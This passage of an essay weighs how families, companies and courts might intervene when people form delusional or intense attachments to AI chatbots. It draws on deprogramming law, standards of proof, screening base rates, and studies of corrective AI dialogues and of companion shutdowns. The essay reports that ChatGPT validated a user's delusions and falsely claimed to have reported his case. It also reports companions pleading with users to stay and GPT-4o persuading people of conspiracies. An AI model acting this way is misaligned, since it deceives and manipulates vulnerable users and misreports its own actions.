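Their own psychologist gave them three tests that he said would reveal symptoms like those of prisoners of war, and he found no such symptoms. Their psychiatrist called coercive persuasion speculative unless it involved drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear. The judge in *Fishman* made a similar finding about expert opinion 13 years later. But the psychiatrist had also testified against guardianship laws of this kind, so neither side's experts were neutral.

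Vavuris granted the conservatorships on March 24 without saying which facts he thought the parents had proved. He said he could see a parent's love for a child and added, "I don't even have to go beyond that." The parents' love explains why they went to court, but it isn't evidence that their children had lost the ability to reason.

### What the appeal court decided

Four days later, the Court of Appeal barred the parents from using anyone to change their children's beliefs while it considered the case. It eventually set aside the two orders still in dispute.

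Justice Sims wrote that the "artful or designing persons" test was too vague for "the world of ideas". It might work for property, because a court can measure how much money someone has lost. But advertisers and salesmen try to influence everyone all the time, and a court has no agreed set of religious truths against which to measure deception. Someone looking for salvation, or joining a political cause, could not know what might put her in another person's custody. A judge or jury would have to rely mostly on their own opinion of her choices.

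By that reasoning, a court could examine Daniel's payments but not his belief that the chatbot is conscious.

The court also held that the law did not authorise these orders, even if its wording was clear enough. All five had food, clothing and shelter and were able to get them. If the parents thought that brainwashing had made their children ill, they had to use the mental health law, with its protections for patients. Sims wrote that to do less "is to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

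The third ground was religious freedom. A court that asks whether faith or coercive persuasion changed someone's life is already questioning whether the faith is valid. The court therefore held that the state could not confine a believer and treat her against her will unless her actions left her "gravely disabled". In California, that meant she could not provide for her basic needs. The court added that freedom of association would also protect members of a political group, and that the state could still prosecute fraud.

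Some beliefs formed with chatbots might qualify for the same protection. According to Siegel, American courts asked only whether a belief held the same place in a person's life as an orthodox belief in God. A committed spiralist's beliefs could probably meet that test, but Allan Brooks's belief that he had made a mathematical discovery probably could not.

The court in *Katz* accepted that reasonable people could differ over the theory of the parents' experts, and that the testimony, if believed, supported a finding of brainwashing. It did not decide that the parents were wrong about the facts, and it left open how much proof such cases require. The "test of certainty" in the opinion comes from criminal law and concerns how clearly legislators must write a law, not how sure a judge must be. A Washington, D.C., court had gone further in 1975, when Wendy Helander's parents claimed that the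 church held her by psychological pressure. It examined the church's methods and found that the evidence did not support the claim.

By the time of the ruling, three of the five had dropped their cases while in their parents' custody. Lawyers for one of them, Underwood, told the court they could not tell whether she had signed the papers freely. Christianity Today reported in June 1977 that all four women had gone to Tucson for a month of rehabilitation and that only the man, John Hovard, had returned to the church. Underwood now believed she had been "definitely under mind control", while Hovard said deprogramming was brainwashing.

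The recantations don't show who was right. The women said they had changed their minds after hearing both sides in court and talking to former members between sessions. If so, argument had done much to change their minds before the custody began. But deprogrammers also spent some time with them before the court intervened. The parents' psychiatrist had considered Underwood's symptoms more fixed than the others', yet within about a week of the order she had filed her consent to a conservatorship. Either her condition was much easier to reverse than he thought, or custody can easily change what people say.

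### The same signs in AI users

Many of the signs in *Katz* also appear in accounts of AI relationships. People talk about little else, pick up stock phrases, sleep less, give away money and can't find fault with the chatbot. Much of the evidence comes from users who later changed their minds, such as those who described their delusions to CBS News. There is less evidence about what their families noticed at the time, and almost none about families who were alarmed over nothing.

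A warning sign is useful only if it is more common among people in trouble than among others. Doctoral students, new parents and people in love also lose sleep and keep talking about one thing. Ruth's children could truthfully say much of what Underwood's father said, including that she was oddly cheerful.

Suppose that one in five people whose relatives are seriously worried about them is in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that 90% of those in crisis talk of little but the chatbot, as do 30% of the others. Noticing this sign would raise the chance of a crisis from 20% to about 43%. That is a good reason to ask questions, but a crisis is still less likely than not. Going three nights without sleep and not feeling tired is much rarer among healthy people than talking of little but a chatbot, so Omar's sister has better evidence than Daniel's brother.

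A clean medical history shouldn't reassure families much. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre were patients in their first episode of psychosis, so their relatives probably had no earlier episode to compare it with.

How someone responds to a contrary fact is usually more informative than how much she has changed, and it is roughly what capacity tests examine. Underwood's father described what his daughter believed and how she sounded, but he didn't describe showing her evidence that should have changed her mind and seeing how she responded.

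### Clear and convincing evidence

Two years after *Katz*, the US Supreme Court decided how sure a court must be before it commits someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for six years when police arrested him in December 1975 for allegedly threatening his mother. She asked a court to commit him. At trial he conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was dangerous, but the jury found against him.

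In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Burger described three standards of proof. In an ordinary dispute about money, a claimant only has to show that their case is more likely than not, so the two sides share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so it bears almost all of that risk. Courts use a standard in between, usually called "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud and deportation.

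The court held that indefinite commitment requires at least the middle standard, because wrongly confining a person harms him much more than releasing him would harm the state. Burger also worried about the kind of evidence the parents offered in *Katz*. Everyone behaves oddly at times, he wrote, and a jury might commit someone over "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct".

Burger gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Psychiatrists depend so much on impressions that they could seldom meet that standard. Leaving a seriously ill person untreated does not help them. And if a court commits someone by mistake, doctors, relatives and friends will have chances to notice and correct it. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article, argues that the court should have required the criminal standard anyway and left experts and legislators to deal with the unreliability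 of psychiatric opinion.

Burger's reasons seem adequate to me for a hospital, but they don't apply to confinement meant to change a belief. In a deprogramming, the relatives who might have noticed a mistake were paying for the deprogramming. And in *Katz*, the parents' own psychiatrist found no standard illness in Underwood that would go untreated if she went free. Anyone who wants to confine an adult to change their beliefs should have to meet a higher standard of proof than Addington's doctors did.

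Burger gave no number for any of the standards, and he admitted that nobody had directly studied how jurors understood them. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, treats "more likely than not" as anything above 50% and "clear and convincing" as substantially higher. According to *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), where the law sets its standards is a policy question that probability theory can't settle. But probability theory can be used to show what a given standard implies about the harm of being wrong.

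### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that an intervention is warranted, B the benefit if it is, and C the cost if it is a mistake. Someone who intervenes has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Intervening is better than doing nothing when:

1. pB > (1 − p)C
2. pB + pC > C
3. p > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of C to B matters. The ratios below are illustrative:

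| Intervention | Cost of a mistake | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic message with a helpline number | 0.01B | 1% |
| Honest conversation | 0.1B | 9% |
| Step that does equal good or harm | B | 50% |
| Confinement | 9B | 90% |

A friend who is only 15% sure that something is wrong should still raise it, but a family should not confine someone even if they are 80% sure. Much of the disagreement over intervention may come from people applying the same level of confidence to raising a concern and to confining someone.

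*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) discusses a threshold of the same form for jurors, based on a reward for being right and a penalty for being wrong. It points out that these values differ from crime to crime, so a juror who uses one fixed threshold will not do the most good. The same applies to a relative who asks for "proof" without saying what she plans to do with it.

The probability in the formula has to cover everything that makes the intervention warranted. If a brother is 70% sure that Daniel's judgment has failed and 70% sure that a spending freeze would help, and the two are independent, he should be only 49% sure of both. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* notes that a court may accept each claim separately without multiplying their probabilities. The brother has to multiply them, because his intervention is a mistake if either belief is false.

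An intervention's benefit should also be measured against the best gentler option. Suppose confinement would do ten units of good if warranted and ten units of harm if not, which gives a threshold of 50%. If a conversation would have achieved eight of those ten units of good, confinement adds only two, and the threshold rises to 83%.

Fear lowers the amount of proof people require. A parent in 1979 who thought of Jonestown could reasonably regard the benefit of a rescue as a hundred times the harm of a mistake, and would then need to be only 1% sure that the group was harmful. That reasoning would have justified seizing members of almost any new religion. The parent mistakenly treated death as certain if the group was harmful at all. Most converts were not going to die as a result of joining, so she should have multiplied the value of saving a life by the probability that this particular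 group would lead to her child's death.

Finally, the formula treats the loss of liberty as one harm among others, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Someone who thinks a capable adult has a right to refuse help will say that meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient to justify intervening. On that view, it would be wrong for Ruth's family to take away her companion even if they were 95% sure she would be happier without it.

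### Screening a million users

Companies have much more information than families do, and could in principle automatically look for users in trouble. This is difficult because serious trouble is rare.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that this October 2025 figure might change materially as its methods and users changed.

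Suppose the rate is right and a company screens a million users with an impressive detector. It catches 90% of those who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No such signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

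The detector flags about 10,600 people, but only about 6% of them are true cases. The rest are false alarms, because true cases are so rare that wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else adds far more people than correctly flagging 90% of the true cases. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the rare cases.

A flag of this kind makes it less than 9% likely that the user is a true case, which is too low to justify a conversation but easily high enough to justify an automatic message with a helpline number. For half of flagged users to be true cases, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,600 healthy users. For 90% to be true cases, the threshold for confinement, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 14,000.

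A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If a clinician interviewed all 10,623 flagged users and correctly classified 90% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones, she would confirm 567 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so 36% of the users she confirmed would be true cases. If she only reread the messages that had set off the detector, she would tend to repeat its mistakes, and the second check would add much less.

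The 0.07% is uncertain for the same reason. A system that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,400 would produce that figure even if nobody were ill, and OpenAI does not say how far it corrected for false alarms. The 71% to 77% agreement it reports among clinicians was about whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were ill.

None of this counts against a sister who has watched Omar stay awake for three nights, because she didn't pick him at random from a million people. If one in five people in his position is in crisis, the detector that was right 6% of the time would be right about 96% of the time. Evidence that is nearly worthless for screening strangers can be very strong for someone who already has good reason to worry.

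### What chat logs can prove

The parents in *Katz* had no record of what recruiters had told their children, whereas chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, in what order, and often who raised an idea first. Without Brooks's transcript, it would have been very hard to show that ChatGPT had reassured him whenever he asked for a reality check.

But a log proves only what the chatbot wrote, not whether it was true. Adler had to ask OpenAI to learn that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it had reported his case.

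A log is even less reliable as evidence of what the user believed. People test chatbots, joke with them, write fiction with them and play characters. Moore and colleagues revised their AI labelling tool many times to help it tell role-play from sincere statements. Two of the researchers then checked every message the tool had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, because these topics were so sensitive. They upheld 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. These messages came from people who had already suffered serious harm. Real threats are rarer among ordinary users, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flagged messages.

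Calling a conversation role-play doesn't always settle the question either. One participant in the same study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. To tell when the participant stopped treating the story as fiction, a reader would need the later messages and some knowledge of what the person did offline. The researchers had such evidence for some participants because journalists had investigated and confirmed the events.

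Excerpts can mislead even when every word is genuine. One selection from Brooks's transcript could show a careful man repeatedly asking whether he was deluded, while another could show a man who had learned from ChatGPT that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. A relative in a dispute has an obvious reason to choose one over the other. Even a complete export may leave out deleted chats and conversations on other accounts or with other chatbots.

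Moore and colleagues say their tool can't determine whether a conversation is delusional, and recommend it only for broad statistics or for finding messages that people should then read. On some labels it did little better than chance. When it judged whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, its agreement with the human reviewers was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers agreed with one another at only 0.45.

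Reading someone's chats also intrudes on their privacy, even if nothing comes of it. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and fantasies, often because they expect no one else to find out, though they may be wrong. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by the Pulitzer Center, describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages. One reviewer felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

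This loss of privacy matters to the threshold because it harms everyone whose chats a company or relative reads, including the great majority who are well. It may also make matters worse for a family. If Daniel finds out that his brother has secretly copied his conversations, he has a new reason to believe the chatbot when it tells him that people are against it.

It is better to ask for access to the conversations. Adler read Brooks's transcript with his permission, and Moore and colleagues' participants agreed to share theirs. Daniel's brother could ask to see the full conversations around each payment, and the two brothers could compare them with the bank statements. If the chatbot wrote that the last transfer had paid to move its mind to a safer server, they could check whether the money went to a company that runs servers.

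## Methods of intervention and whether they can be undone

Even a careful family will sometimes intervene when it shouldn't, so it matters whether the family can repair the damage. This is why the fifth premise of the argument for intervening requires the remedy to be reversible, as well as to restore judgment.

An intervention is fully reversible if the user can afterwards return to the relationship, if she can re-examine the belief freely, with nobody rewarding one answer, and if side effects such as grief, lost trust in her family or a record of having been committed to hospital do not last. A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a user released from confinement can reopen the app the same day, though she may never trust her parents again. If the companion app has closed, she is free to think what she likes but cannot return to the relationship.

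The table lists the methods roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. This order is a judgment, and someone who cared only about getting the companion back would put shutdown last.

| Method | Return to the relationship | Free re-examination of the belief | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | Usually slight |
| Exit counselling | Yes | Yes, if she really can leave | Some loss of trust if the family surprised her |
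| Peer support group | Yes | Mostly, though groups have favourite answers | Usually slight |
| Evidence-based AI dialogue | Yes | Yes, if she can check the facts | Possibly more trust in AI |
| Usage limits and break prompts | Yes, when the limit ends | Yes | Irritation |
| Change to the model's behaviour | Only if the company reverses it | Yes | Grief, often for weeks |
| Deletion of memory or persona | Partly, from saved copies | Yes, but with less to examine | Grief, lost records |
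| Shutdown | Only as a copy elsewhere | Yes | Grief, sometimes severe |
| Confinement | Yes, after release | No, while it lasts | Broken trust, sometimes a permanent record |

### Talking, counselling and support groups

There is little research on what happens when worried relatives simply talk to someone about a chatbot. The main risk is losing that person's trust. A daughter who laughs at her mother's AI husband can apologise, but her mother may still not tell her if the companion later starts asking for money.

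Exit counselling is a voluntary discussion intended to help someone reconsider a group or belief. It can cover much of the same material as a deprogramming, including criticism of the group, accounts from former members, and explanations of how influence works. But the person can leave at any time, so the counsellor has to keep her interest. Her agreement is also more likely to be sincere, because she doesn't need to agree in order to go home.

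Calling an intervention exit counselling doesn't guarantee that it is voluntary. The Cult Awareness Network's hotline referred callers to exit counsellors, but it sometimes gave out a deprogrammer's details too. A family hiring an exit counsellor should ask what he will do if the person tells him to leave. If the family surprises her with the meeting in a remote cabin and keeps the car keys, her participation isn't meaningfully voluntary.

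Evidence that exit counselling works is weak. No controlled trial seems to exist, and a counsellor's success rate is hard to interpret because so many people leave groups without help. At the rate Eileen Barker found in the Unification Church, a counsellor who met 100 new recruits and had no effect on them could still report more than 50 departures within two years. The people who agree to several days of discussion may also be the ones who already have doubts. In AI relationships, the counsellor also often has no group to expose, and the user may already know everything the counsellor could tell them about language models.

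Support groups have mostly formed around loss. When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, many of its users comforted one another in online forums, according to Syracuse University. Jaime Banks, a researcher there who studied them, worried that people whose grief nobody recognised would go through it alone. Groups can also help someone who wants to end an AI relationship. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of about 800 Reddit posts on such endings, one person who had quit wrote that the most important thing was "I did not stay alone in my own head with it."

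These are individual reports, and nobody seems to have compared people who joined a group with similar people who didn't. Groups also have their own loyalties. Members of some forums help one another rebuild lost companions, while a group of former users may expect a newcomer to call her relationship an addiction. But she can close either page, so she can escape this pressure much more easily than she could leave a room full of deprogrammers.

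### AI dialogues that correct beliefs

The best-tested way to change a belief is a short conversation with an AI system that argues against it. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to rebut that evidence over three rounds, in about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about something else. The rebuttals cut belief by about 20% on average.

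The 20% is a drop in people's confidence, not the share who changed their minds. In the first of the two main experiments, 27% of those who heard the rebuttals ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most of the others still leaned towards the theory but were less sure of it. The effect had not shrunk when the researchers asked the same people again after ten days and two months. It was smaller, at about 6 points out of 100, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

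Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) later tested the method where few facts were available, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogues lowered belief by about 7 points, roughly half the effect in the earlier experiments. Evidence of a lasting effect was mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had received the rebuttals were less likely than others to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. In the Kirk follow-up, those who had received the rebuttals were no less suspicious than others about a church shooting, though they scored slightly lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

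These smaller effects are probably a better guide to what to expect with delusional spirals. A model's training data includes a great deal about the moon landing but nothing about the soulmate who was supposed to meet Micky Small on a beach. For a private belief like hers, the model can mostly point out what is missing and suggest a way to check. The AI also relied more on urging caution about what nobody yet knew when it discussed the Trump shooting.

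Another follow-up, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), tested which features make the dialogues work by changing or removing one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, the ordinary dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. No other change clearly weakened the effect, including presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect.

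Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds also made little difference, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so openness may make the dialogue slightly less effective. Even so, anyone who wants to use such a dialogue has no good excuse for disguising its purpose.

The researchers suggest that people might do about as well as the AI if they had the same evidence. If so, Daniel's brother should spend less time trying to sound sympathetic and more time finding out where the payments went. He could put what he finds in a letter, which Daniel can reread without anyone watching his face. He shouldn't treat the debate result as a reason to argue every Sunday, though, because participants had no history with the AI and wouldn't have to deal with it again.

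None of these experiments tested people in a delusional spiral, and none was about love, so they offer little guidance on Omar's case or Ruth's.

### Restoring judgment or replacing it

The finding about facts is the best reason to think that these dialogues restore judgment. People with good judgment respond to evidence, and the conversations worked by supplying it, with charm contributing little. People who described themselves as more open to evidence also changed their beliefs more, although the researchers asked them about this openness only some days afterwards.

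But AI can use the same methods to mislead. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version had nearly the same effects. Participants rated the misleading AI higher for argument and new information. So if Daniel says a corrective dialogue was very convincing, his family can conclude only that the AI was persuasive.

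The experimenters then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped to slightly below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the false beliefs were minutes old, and the experimenters had just admitted to planting them. Allan Brooks had three weeks to build on his false beliefs, and no such admission to start from. GPT-4o also became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it was instructed to use only accurate information, which may be a more useful result in practice. A corrective AI that has to stick to accurate claims is therefore safer than one instructed only to persuade.

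Even the dialogues that argued against the theory raised participants' trust in generative AI, by 0.37 on a seven-point scale. This side effect is harmless for most people, but it is close to the opposite of what a remedy should do for someone who got into trouble by trusting a chatbot too much.

A chatbot that only asks questions may not avoid the problem. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested one that asked people for their reasons and then their reservations, without adding any facts. It weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and so did written exercises without a chatbot. But an exercise about reservations had about as much effect on ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism. A method that makes people less sure of whatever they are asked about doesn't obviously improve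 their judgment. If Ruth's children used it to question her about her companion and she began to doubt her feelings, the same questions about her friendship with a neighbour might have made her doubt that too.

I think whether a second AI restores judgment depends on what the person can do after the conversation ends. If Daniel can explain why his payments can't free the chatbot, and can confirm it with an engineer or an invoice, the AI has given him reasons that are now his own. If he can only say that Gemini told him so, he has just replaced one authority with another. The new one may well be more accurate, which could protect his savings, but he would be just as vulnerable the next time a chatbot was wrong.

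### Usage limits and break prompts

Limits on use change behavior without changing the belief or attachment, so they are easy to reverse. Little is known about how well they work for users of AI companions. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, cite research in which heavy users of video games or social media became irritable or anxious when they lost access. By analogy, the first days of a strict limit on a companion will probably be unpleasant. This discomfort wouldn't prove that the limit was harmful or that the person was addicted.

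A polite on-screen reminder to take a break is also a weak counter to messages from the companion pleading with the user to stay, and stopping those messages would probably help more. A cap on free messages may only lead attached users to pay for more.

Limits that people set for themselves raise the fewest objections. One of the Reddit users in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had a separate, non-romantic AI assistant help draw up rules for leaving an AI companion. The rules forbade going back to the chat, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement. The user often wanted to break them but reported keeping them. Nobody else had to judge whether the attachment was authentic, and the user could have dropped the rules at any time.

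### When a company changes the companion

In February 2023 Replika, which had many romantic users, removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted back the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the change as a natural experiment on what happens when a companion no longer seems to be the same individual. Because users didn't choose the timing, a sudden rise in distress after the change is much better evidence of causation than the usual finding that distressed people use companions.

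After the company changed Replika, posts about mental health on the app's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% of the total to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), and some users reported suicidal thoughts. That is a fivefold increase, but such posts were still only about one in 150, and people who post on a forum are probably more attached than those who don't. In March the company let users who had joined before February switch back to the old version, but by then people had spent weeks believing that their partner was gone.

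Smaller changes had hurt users too. Users described "post-update blues" when an update left their Replika with a different manner or missing memories. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports that these episodes lasted from a few hours to a couple of months. Some users restored the old personality by voting its replies up or down, but the next big update reset it. The sadness evidently passed for most people, though the study relied on what users chose to write about.

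OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o affected far more people. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. Users called the new model cold and robotic, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then retired it in February 2026, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote of losing "a friend of my heart" and crying all morning. Others complained only that the new model was worse at reasoning.

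*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from the protest movement, Keep4o, by theme. Of the roughly 57,000 posts the researchers could classify, 30% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and about 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. Users also discussed how much notice they got, how quickly GPT-4o was retired and whether its replacement was ready. The posts came from people who had joined a protest, so these figures can't be used to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users minded the retirement.

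One researcher saw the protests themselves as a safety concern, arguing that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal. That could be true of some users, but a company that thinks this way can dismiss any complaint, much as deprogrammers did. Some of the complaints were about reasoning errors, which OpenAI could check.

The studies of Replika and GPT-4o measured distress and opinion. They didn't measure whether anyone's judgment improved, so they can't show that changing a model works as a remedy, even when the new model flatters users less.

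### Deletion and shutdown

Many users think of a companion as separate from the software that runs it. They save chat logs and character descriptions and load them into another service, hoping to carry the companion across. This may not fully undo a deletion, because a companion's manner comes from the model as well as from these records, and users can export only the records. One user in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 would have all the memories of the user's GPT-4o "family", but that the family members would not be the same beings.

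Hope of getting a companion back can also prolong the pain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to fix it. One kept reloading old conversations, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who saw the loss as final, or who had chosen to end the relationship themselves, were more likely to reflect on it and move on. Those who chose to leave were probably more ready to do so, which may explain much of the difference. Still, a married man who deleted a roleplay app because it was taking him away from his family wrote that he felt empty and broken.

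This finding complicates the case for reversible methods. Reversibility protects the user if the intervener was wrong, but uncertainty about whether the companion will return may be worse for her than a clear loss. An intervention can be reversible without this uncertainty if its terms are definite, as in "You can have it back on the first of the month." A vague condition such as "we'll see how you do" invites her to look for a way around the block.

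Users of the AI companion app Soulmate had about a week's notice before it closed, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Scientific American noted that this gave them a chance to say goodbye. Banks surveyed 58 users around the time of the closure. Most experienced the closure as a literal or metaphorical death, and many planned for it with their companion. Most then saved the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. Closing one app while others stay open would therefore probably fail to end the strongest attachments.

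In China, a government rule had the same effect on a much larger scale. From July 15, 2026, it banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba and ByteDance removed the companion features from their big chatbots, Qwen and Doubao, that day. Qwen's users lost their companions immediately. Doubao's users had three months to move theirs to a sister app before permanent deletion, although many doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew. Comparing the two groups would be useful for studying whether notice reduces grief.

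Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, banned users under 18 from open-ended chat after the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used it intensively for months. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed but report that several users found it "absolute hell". Those reports come from a handful of posts, and how the banned teenagers fared as a group is unknown. The ban was temporary for each user, who could come back at 18.

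That may no longer hold. On October 12, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced that the company had filed for bankruptcy and would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. It also told users how to export their data. On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the consumer platform, at more than $32 million. The sale still needs court approval, with hearings due on December 7 and 8. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories would pass to the new owner, but those of under-18s would not, so a 17-year-old who has been waiting to return may find that her characters are gone.

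### Designing an ending

Psychotherapists plan for the end of treatment, and Kelly and colleagues argue that makers of AI mental-health tools should do the same. They distinguish whether a company planned a change from whether it told users, two questions that companies tend to conflate. A scheduled safety update, for example, is still abrupt for users who get no warning. Kelly and colleagues also discuss what they call "zombie AI", a system that still answers but no longer behaves like the one the user knew, as happened with Replika's companions.

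If there is time, Kelly and colleagues recommend tapering, so that the tool gradually does less while the user practises coping without it. If there isn't, they say the system should at least explain what is happening, treat distress as reasonable and help the user plan what to do next. They recommend a longer taper and contact with a human for people at risk of suicide. They would still rather preserve some form of access than have even the best-planned ending, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that planning for the end improves results.

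Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and propose companions with a built-in ending. Their prototype is a cloud, chosen because people know that clouds disperse. When a user does something like contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to consider ending the relationship. In another version, the cloud proposes the ending and tells her that "the things you practiced here" will leave with her. She then reviews what she has learned and joins other users in a ritual that marks the companion as meaningful but not real. These are mock-ups intended to start a discussion, and no one has tested them on grieving users.

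The design suits someone who wants a companion to practise on and who knew from the start that it would end. But it is based on the assumption that an AI relationship ought to be a step towards human ones, and Ruth doesn't think of her companion as practice. If her app adopted the design in an update, her AI husband, who had never mentioned leaving, would suggest ending the relationship and congratulate her on her progress. For people like her, the useful parts of the design are advance notice, a complete export and the choice of when to stop.

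### Confinement

Confinement allows the least free re-examination of these methods, because a captive who can leave only by giving the answer the captors want can't weigh a belief on its merits. Deprogramming therefore failed the fifth premise even when the convert's group was harmful. It could be undone only in the sense that people could return to the group, and Wendy Helander's affidavit was an attempt to prevent even that.

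A hospital stay for mania is different because Omar could go home after two weeks sleeping normally, without renouncing anything, and free to reopen the chat. But the record of his detention would stay in his file, and if he felt his sister had tricked him into going, he might hide the next sleepless night from her.

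## Who may act, and what guards against misuse

The sixth premise of the argument for intervening is that the person or body intervening has standing, meaning the right to take that particular step. Omar's sister may call a doctor, but she may not lock him in the spare room until the doctor arrives. Someone can be right about the other five premises and still lack standing. A stranger who reads Daniel's posts online may correctly conclude that he is wasting his savings, but still has no right to freeze his account.

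### Family, friends and the people they hire

A shared life gives relatives the right to say what they think and to decide what they themselves will do. Daniel's brother can refuse to lend him money, and Ruth's daughter can decline to set a place for the AI companion at Christmas. Unlike a company, relatives also know what the person was like before the AI relationship, although they may know very little about what the person tells the chatbot.

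Most worried relatives are sincere, so it is easy to overlook what they stand to gain. Ruth's children may inherit whatever she doesn't spend, and they would no longer have to explain her husband to the neighbours. Daniel's brother may have to support him if the money runs out. These relatives can still speak up, but someone else should make any decision that Ruth or Daniel would have to obey. They can call a doctor, alert a bank or petition a court, and each can refuse. An old friend with no claim on the house may be the best person to raise the subject first.

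A family can't give a hired helper more authority over an adult than it has itself. An exit counsellor may talk to Daniel for as long as Daniel agrees, whoever is paying. Payment doesn't create a right to hold him against his will, though deprogrammers acted as if it did. A paid helper also knows the person least, having usually just met him, and has the clearest financial interest in finding something wrong.

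### Clinicians

A clinician's authority normally comes from the patient's consent or, without it, from mental health law. She can examine Omar, which a company can't, and compare him with other patients. Her claims about what made him ill are less certain. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report a case of new psychosis in a chatbot user and say it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse. A psychiatrist also has no special knowledge of whether machines are conscious.

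Clinicians usually gain little from any one diagnosis, but one side in a lawsuit may be paying for the opinion, or the clinician may be building a reputation on a new syndrome. In either case, a second clinician should examine the person without relying on the first one's notes or the family's account.

### A court order against an absent user

An American court has ordered a company to keep an adult away from a chatbot without hearing from him. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), describes the case. A woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the name Jane Doe over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She alleged that it had affirmed his beliefs that he had cured sleep apnea and that the medical industry was out to get him. She also said he had used it to write dozens of fake psychological reports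 about her and had sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. According to Doe, the criminal court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release because the state had been too slow to transfer him from jail. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the civil court to bar him from all OpenAI products and to make the company ensure he had not opened new accounts.

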